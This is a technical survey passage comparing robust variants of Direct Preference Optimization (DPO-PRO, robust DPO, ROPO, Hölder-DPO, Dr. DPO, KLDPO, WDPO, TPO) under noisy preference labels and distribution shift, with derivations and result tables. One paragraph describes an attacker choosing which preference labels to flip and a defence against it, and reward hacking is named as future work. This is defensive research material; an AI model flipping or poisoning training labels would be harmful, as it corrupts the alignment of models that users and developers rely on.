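DPO-PRO, by Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a soft estimate q of the chance that people prefer the first response to the second. The estimate can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a judge model or a reward model's scores. The method then assumes that the true chance p is the one that makes the current policy's loss highest, within the limit

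(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

With m as the margin of the first response over the second, the worst case has a closed form:

- If m is positive, p = q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or 0 if that is negative.
- If m is negative, p = q + √(ρq(1 − q)), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Training uses p as the soft label. The resulting loss equals DPO's loss on the soft label q plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|, except where p reaches 0 or 1. For a given |m|, the penalty is largest when q is near 0.5. At ρ = 0.1, the target margin falls from 1 to 0.37 for a pair with q = 0.73, and to zero for every pair with q between 0.35 and 0.65.

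DPO-PRO adds one short formula per pair to the training computation, but obtaining the soft estimates takes additional resources. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, q is 0 or 1 and the penalty is zero, so DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO. In this most common case, it offers no protection unless the developer smooths the labels first.

Kim and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with soft labels from a reward model. They added noise by replacing each label q with (1 − a)q + a(1 − q), where a is the noise rate. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat the dataset's preferred ones. Dr. DPO is an earlier method that guards against the worst reweighting of the pairs.

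| Method | Reward model as judge, no noise (%) | Reward model, a = 0.3 (%) | Reward model, a = 0.6 (%) | GPT-4o-mini as judge, no noise (%) | GPT-4o-mini, a = 0.3 (%) | GPT-4o-mini, a = 0.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

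Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level when the reward model is the judge, but both rivals beat it at 0.3. This is not surprising, because the noise turns a q of 0.9 into 0.66, so the labels are already too close to 0.5 before DPO-PRO shrinks the margins further. DPO-PRO does lead at 0.6, but there the noise has reversed most preferences, and a method can win by learning less from them.

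In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme that must decide whom to phone. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons without noise and 63.9% with noise at 0.3, while DPO fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Much of DPO-PRO's 29-point gain is probably due to chance, since worse data should not improve its results.

### What happened when researchers flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. With the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Training passed over the data only about 1.6 times, too few for much memorization of pairs, so the lack of a lower bound on robust DPO's loss had little chance to affect the result.

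On Anthropic's dialogues, where the true error rate is unknown, ε = 0.1 was chosen from four values by implicit reward accuracy, a doubtful guide because it tracks quality poorly. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

Robust DPO did less well in Liang and colleagues' larger test. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on the TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. The opponents were an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and the dataset's preferred summaries for TL;DR:

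| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips (%) | UltraFeedback, 20% (%) | UltraFeedback, 40% (%) | TL;DR, no flips (%) | TL;DR, 20% (%) | TL;DR, 40% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| IPO | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

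IPO and robust DPO hardly differ from DPO here. But IPO helped with Llama-2-7B on the summaries, where its win rate with 40% of the labels flipped was 51.6%, compared with 35.2% for DPO.

ROPO's 16-point lead on summaries with no added flips is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues infer from it that the original labels are very noisy, but ROPO, unlike the methods it was compared with, also trains on new pairs. In an ablation on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it to 88.1%, and the new pairs added nothing.

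The ROPO experiments also tracked quality over training, which few of these papers do. On summarization with 20% of the preference labels flipped, Mistral's win rate under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while under ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. Wrong labels therefore seem to speed up the decline in quality late in training. Without KL measurements, it is unclear whether ROPO avoids that decline or only postpones it.

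Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual chat dataset. Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 58.0% for DPO and 57.4% for robust DPO. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 64.7%, 60.2% and 59.9%.

A policy trained with Hölder-DPO can also be used to estimate the share of wrong labels, which came to about 25% for Anthropic's dialogues. That may be too low, because the same setting of γ gave 24% in a film review test where the true share was 40%. On a cleaned version of the dialogues with planted flips, however, the estimates were nearly exact. The method also assumes that a good model would assign almost zero probability to every flipped label. If 27% of people prefer the other answer, their votes look like errors too. Still, removing the suspect pairs improved every method tested, and DPO on the remaining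 data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. For a developer who can train twice, filtering the data this way may be the best use of Hölder-DPO.

### Errors that are not random

All these experiments flipped labels at random. *RE-PO* lists unclear instructions, uneven expertise and low-effort or hostile feedback among the causes of real label noise, and few of these flip labels at random.

In the milder case, the error rate varies from pair to pair but stays below half. A single ε is then too high for easy pairs and too low for hard ones. Symmetric losses still train the policy to prefer the better response in every pair, at least if it can fit each pair separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models a separate flip probability for each pair and includes it in the predicted chance of the recorded label, but that probability still has to be estimated.

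The worse case is a mistake that most annotators share. Suppose 60% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. With many labels, DPO gives the right answer a margin of −0.41. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 moves the margin further in the wrong direction, to −0.69, and a symmetric loss drives it toward minus infinity. Filtering out the pairs with the highest loss can also make the problem worse, because once the policy has learned the shared mistake, those are the pairs labelled by the careful minority. No change to the loss can fix this by itself because, as Ferrara and colleagues proved, a shared bias can't be detected from the judgments alone.

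An attacker would choose which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that gives less weight to pairs whose responses differ most in the model's features, because flipping those labels can move the policy furthest. Flipping a label doesn't change the size of that difference, so the attacker can't use flips to raise a pair's weight. The defence needs an upper limit on the number of flips, and it also gives less weight to honest comparisons between very different responses, which may be among the most informative in the data.

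## Losses that guard against a shift in the data

Even when every label in the preference data is right, a model trained on it can perform badly for its users. They may have different tastes from the people who labelled the data, or they may ask kinds of questions that are rare in it. Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for such changes by minimizing the average loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance of the observed one, rather than on the observed data itself.

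Several groups have applied this idea to DPO, using different measures of distance. Two of the methods use the same exponential weights but with opposite signs in the exponent, so one gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy fits worst, and the other gives those pairs almost no weight.

### Computing the worst case

Let P be the distribution of the training pairs and ℓ the DPO loss on a pair. The robust objective is

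min over π of max over Q of E_Q(ℓ), subject to D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

D is a distance between distributions, and the radius ρ limits how far Q can be from the data. The distributions within the radius form the uncertainty set. At ρ = 0, the objective is the same as DPO's.

Solving this directly would mean searching over distributions after every change to the policy. If D is the KL divergence, the search has an exact answer. Give pair i of n the weight q_i, and replace the limit on distance with a penalty of τ per nat. The worst case then maximizes

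Σ q_i ℓ_i − τ · Σ q_i log(n · q_i)

This is the KL-penalized objective from which DPO comes, with the training data in place of the reference policy, the loss in place of the reward and τ in place of β. Its solution has the same form as π_opt:

q_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)

Each pair's weight grows exponentially with its loss. Putting these weights back into the objective turns the maximum over distributions into a problem with one unknown, called the dual:

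min over τ > 0 of τρ + τ · log(average of exp(ℓ/τ))

In practice, developers usually choose the temperature τ and let it determine the radius. A small τ corresponds to a large radius.

Suppose a batch has two pairs, with losses of 0.2 and 2.0. The policy ranks the first pair correctly, with a margin of 1.5, and the second wrongly, with a margin of −1.9. At τ = 1 the second pair gets e^2.0/(e^0.2 + e^2.0), or 86% of the weight, and the weighted average loss rises from 1.10 to 1.74. These weights have a KL divergence of 0.28 nats from equal weights, and they give the highest average loss of any weights within that radius. At τ = 10 the second pair gets only 54% of the weight, and at τ = 0.1 it gets nearly all of it.

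### Opposite signs in the exponent

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) use exactly these weights in a method called KLDPO, which computes them over each training batch and multiplies each pair's loss by its weight.

Dr. DPO, introduced by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, uses almost the same weights but with the opposite sign. It weights each pair by exp(−ℓ/β′), where β′ is a temperature like τ and separate from β. Pairs with higher loss therefore get less weight, and the pair with a loss of 2.0 gets 14% instead of 86%.

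The Dr. DPO paper uses the standard definition of distributionally robust optimization, which takes the maximum expected loss over a set of distributions. But its own objective takes the maximum expected log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, so Dr. DPO trains on the most favourable distribution in the set instead of the least favourable. The same sign error affects the paper's theoretical guarantee, which is meant to give an upper bound on the loss on an ideal, error-free version of the data. The proof treats the log-likelihood as a loss, and correcting the sign turns the result into a lower bound.

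Dr. DPO can still be a good method, since a high loss has two common causes. The label may be wrong, so the pair should get little weight, or the label may be right and the pair hard or unusual, so it should get more. Suppose that a tenth of the pairs have a loss of 2.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.2. At a temperature of 1, KLDPO gives that tenth 40% of the total weight, and Dr. DPO gives it 2%. If those pairs come from a minority of users with their own preferences, Dr. DPO nearly removes them from training. If they are labelling mistakes, KLDPO puts 40% of the weight on fitting wrong labels.

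The next table shows how hard each loss pushes on a pair's margin, relative to a pair with a margin of zero in the same batch. Both temperatures are 1.

| Margin | DPO | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 148 |
| −2 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

At this temperature, both methods reduce to simpler losses. Dr. DPO's loss becomes −log of the average of σ(m). Minimizing it over all the data is the same as minimizing the average of σ(−m), the symmetric term in ROPO, so it tolerates random label flips for the same reason. KLDPO's weighted gradient becomes that of the exponential loss, e^(−m), a standard classification loss long known to be sensitive to wrong labels. One pair at a margin of −5 contributes as much to this gradient as about 148 pairs at a margin of zero.

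Neither KLDPO nor Dr. DPO limits the margin when each pair has one label. With many labels per pair and a true margin of 1, KLDPO at τ = 1 settles at a margin of 0.5, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 still drives the margin to infinity.

Down-weighting high-loss pairs suits data from careless annotators, provided that most labels are right and the policy has learned enough for its losses to be informative. At the start of training every loss is 0.69, so every pair gets the same weight. Up-weighting high-loss pairs suits clean labels from a population in which some groups or topics are rare. Real preference data often have both problems, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which one a given pair has.

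### Noise in the reference policy and noise in the pairs

The Dr. DPO paper distinguishes two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise means low-quality responses in the fine-tuning data, which make the reference policy unreliable. Pairwise noise means pairs labeled with the wrong winner.

They argue that DPO already handles pointwise noise through β. Maximizing expected reward within a KL radius η of the reference policy gives the same solution as a KL penalty, with β as the price that enforces the radius. They state the relation as

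β = √(V/(2η))

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. A noisier reference policy calls for a wider search, and so for a smaller β. The formula is accurate only for small radii. With the earlier responses A, B and C, V is 0.24, and a radius of 0.12 nats gives β = 1, which is correct. A radius of 0.92 nats gives 0.36, when the true value is 0.1. Here too the policy looks for the best outcome within the radius, so the robustness is a matter of interpretation.

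Their tests supported the advice to lower β when the fine-tuning data are poor. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and replaced some of the reviews with text from the untuned model. When all the fine-tuning data were of this low quality, DPO did better at β = 0.01 than at β = 0.1. On Anthropic's dialogues, the best β also fell as they put more rejected answers into the fine-tuning data. Lowering β did not repair the damage from wrong labels, so they added the weights.

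In the main test of those weights, Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the dialogues for one epoch, with β = 0.1, β′ = 1 and up to 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy is the implicit reward accuracy on test pairs, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over the preferred answer in the data.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips (%) | Accuracy, 40% flipped (%) | Win rate, no flips (%) | Win rate, 40% flipped (%) |
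|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO leads in every comparison, but its win rate rises by 5 points when 40% of the labels are wrong. The win rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%, in a repeat of the test at a temperature of 0.7. Wrong labels can't teach a model to write better answers, but they may help by slowing its drift from the reference model, since DPO's KL divergence grew more slowly on flipped data. If so, the runs on clean labels had drifted too far, though the paper doesn't test this.

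Dr. DPO also beat DPO with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 (63.7% against 59.1%). On the TL;DR summaries, it won 62.4% of comparisons, against 45.1% for DPO, when both models always picked the most likely token. The original DPO paper reported about 61% for DPO on summaries, so the 45.1% baseline looks weak. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Dr. DPO stayed within 3 points of DPO at every noise level.

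### Results from up-weighting hard pairs

Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO to handle shifts in preferences. In their first test, a classifier scored GPT-2's text for emotions, and the training preferences gave 90% of the weight to fear and 10% to anger. As the evaluation gave more weight to anger, DPO's scores fell a lot while KLDPO's stayed stable. Next they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on equal mixtures of two quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity. KLDPO beat DPO on all five scores used for evaluation, some of which had not been used in training.

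The largest models took a different test. Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the best and worst of ten sampled answers, as ranked by a reward model called ArmoRM, and then measured general skills. KLDPO's lead at 8 billion parameters looks dramatic, but much of it may come from a poor baseline. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same model with plain DPO for one epoch, on other data labelled by the same reward model, and got scores close to KLDPO's:

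| Test | DPO, two epochs (%) | KLDPO, τ = 0.01, two epochs (%) | DPO in the separate study, one epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| Hard mathematics | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 |

A shorter or gentler DPO run might therefore also have avoided the damage that KLDPO avoided. But at 3 billion parameters, KLDPO scored 74% on instruction following, well above both DPO results (55% and 61.5%).

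These runs used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1. Those values are less extreme than they sound because β was 0.01, which made margins and differences in loss tiny. Near a margin of zero, one extra nat in the log-ratio gap changes the loss by about 0.005, which at τ = 0.005 changes a pair's weight by a factor of about 2.7. The right τ therefore depends on β, and a developer who changes one should probably retune the other.

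For policies that are linear in known features, Xu and colleagues bound how fast the estimated parameters approach the robust optimum. The error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) for KLDPO and n^(−1/2) for DPO, where n is the sample size. Halving it takes 16 times as much data for KLDPO and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), is concerned with changes in the prompts and uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The worst case takes a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it all to the pair with the highest. In a batch of 16 at ρ = 0.2, the three easiest pairs lose all their weight, the fourth loses a fifth of its own,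 and the hardest pair's weight rises from 6% to 26%. At ρ = 1 the hardest pair gets everything. (The paper's statement of the objective lacks a minus sign, but its definition of the robust loss has the right one.)

They trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested it on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets. The scores are probably the share of pairs the policy ranks correctly, a measure the paper defines for another benchmark.

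| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH Alignment (unfamiliar) | MT-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The gain is as large on familiar data as on unfamiliar data. A method that gave up some performance on the training distribution for safety elsewhere would gain less on familiar data, so these runs may have benefited from more attention to hard pairs. Mandal and colleagues also trained explicit reward models in the same way. Those improved only slightly at small radii, from 72.3% to 72.9% on RewardBench at ρ = 0.2, and fell to 46.4% at ρ = 1.

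### Moving the data instead of reweighting it

KL weights can only change how much each existing pair counts. The total-variation method has the same limit in practice, because it chooses weights within a batch. Wasserstein distance measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another, so its uncertainty set also includes distributions with texts absent from the data.

Xu and colleagues use it in WDPO. For a small radius, the worst case moves every data point slightly in the direction that raises its loss fastest, and the robust loss is approximately

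average of ℓ + ρ · √(average of ‖∇ℓ‖²)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Tokens are whole numbers and have no gradient, so the implementation uses the token embeddings, the vectors with which the network represents them. It also drops the square root, because an average over the few examples on each GPU would be too noisy. That is an upper bound only where the average squared gradient is above 1.

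The loss has no gradient with respect to a preference label, so the working version of WDPO protects only against small changes in the text of a pair. The shift that motivated WDPO is a change in which answer people prefer. The working version also doesn't bound the margin m. The gradient of ℓ contains the factor σ(−m), so widening a pair's margin tends to reduce the penalty along with the loss.

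WDPO did about as well as KLDPO on the emotion test and the 1-billion-parameter model. It takes more computation because every step needs two gradient computations, so Xu and colleagues didn't run it at 8 billion parameters.

### Shifts at three levels, and a finite margin

Jian and Yang argue that one uncertainty set over whole pairs mixes up different kinds of change. Their method, TPO, gives each kind its own radius:

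- The mixture of user groups may change. After each step, TPO multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss and then brings the weights back within the radius.
- The prompts may change within a group. TPO looks for a small change to the prompt's embedding that raises the loss, and trains on the altered prompt.
- The preferences may change. For every pair, TPO assumes that up to a share ρ of people would choose the other answer.

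Like KLDPO, group weighting gives more weight to higher losses, but it applies the weights to averages over many pairs. Random labelling errors raise every group's loss by about the same amount, so they barely change the weights. Group weighting can therefore protect a minority without giving extra weight to mislabelled pairs, as long as the groups are well chosen.

The third level has a short closed form. Reversing a label adds exactly m to DPO's loss on the pair. If the margin is positive, the worst case is therefore to reverse a share ρ of the labels, and if it is negative, to reverse none. The loss becomes

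log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ · max(0, m)

TPO's loss is conservative DPO's loss for positive margins, with ρ as the error rate, and plain DPO's loss for negative margins. Its target margin is therefore the same as conservative DPO's, log((1 − ρ)/ρ), for ρ up to 0.5, and zero above that. Jian and Yang prove that this target is finite for any ρ above zero. It is 4.6 at ρ = 0.01 and 2.9 at ρ = 0.05. TPO keeps its penalty on ordinary preference data, unlike DPO-PRO, whose uncertainty vanishes for yes-or-no labels.

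To test all three levels, they returned to the emotion task. They sorted the examples into six groups by clustering, then changed the group mixture, swapped words in the prompts for synonyms, and altered the reward that defined the preferences. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly by the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, first without a shift and then with all three shifts together:

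| Method | No shift, average (%) | Combined shift, average (%) | Combined shift, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, label level only | 85.6 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt level only | 85.9 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO | 87.0 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Altering the prompts accounts for most of TPO's gain. The label-level term, which limits the margin, adds less than a point to the average on its own. Dr. DPO scores lower than plain DPO in every column, as one would expect if it ignores informative pairs in data without deliberate errors. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both Dr. DPO and WDPO had lower average accuracy than DPO, with and without a shift.

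The ranking of the methods changes when labels are flipped. When Jian and Yang reversed random pairs, robust DPO, which was designed for this case, did best. When they reversed the pairs with the clearest winners, Dr. DPO did well at low rates of poisoning and TPO did best at high ones. In their tests of general skills, TPO's only notable gain over DPO was in following instructions, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.6% with TPO and 75.4% with DPO. It scored 77.6% with TPO's label-level term switched off.

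### Shifted data and the KL budget

Overoptimization also involves a distribution shift, but the policy causes it by drifting away from the responses in the data. Robustness to other users or prompts doesn't obviously help with this shift, and TPO's uncertainty set excludes it by design, because the set keeps the distribution of responses fixed.

A more basic limitation of reweighting is that if a policy can bring the loss on every pair close to zero, the loss under any reweighting of those pairs is close to zero too. KLDPO, Dr. DPO and the total-variation method therefore allow the same bad solutions as DPO, including the one that moves nearly all the probability to the untested response C. TPO does better because it limits margins, but the policy that gives A 0.0985, B 0.01 and C the rest has a margin of only 1, well below TPO's usual targets. TPO's label-level term would not rule that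 policy out. The limit on margins is also loose when both ρ and β are small.

None of the four papers set out to measure whether a robust loss prevents the decline in quality as KL grows. The nearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who report the KL divergence at the end of the runs with 40% of labels flipped. Dr. DPO had a win rate of 61.7% at a KL of 7.96 nats, and DPO had 49.0% at 8.32 nats, so Dr. DPO's advantage didn't come from drifting further. But one measurement per run can't show whether Dr. DPO's quality would also have peaked and fallen later.

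When Xu and colleagues trained DPO for longer, its instruction-following score on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 62% after two epochs to 53% after four. They compared DPO with KLDPO only at two epochs, and they list reward hacking as future work.
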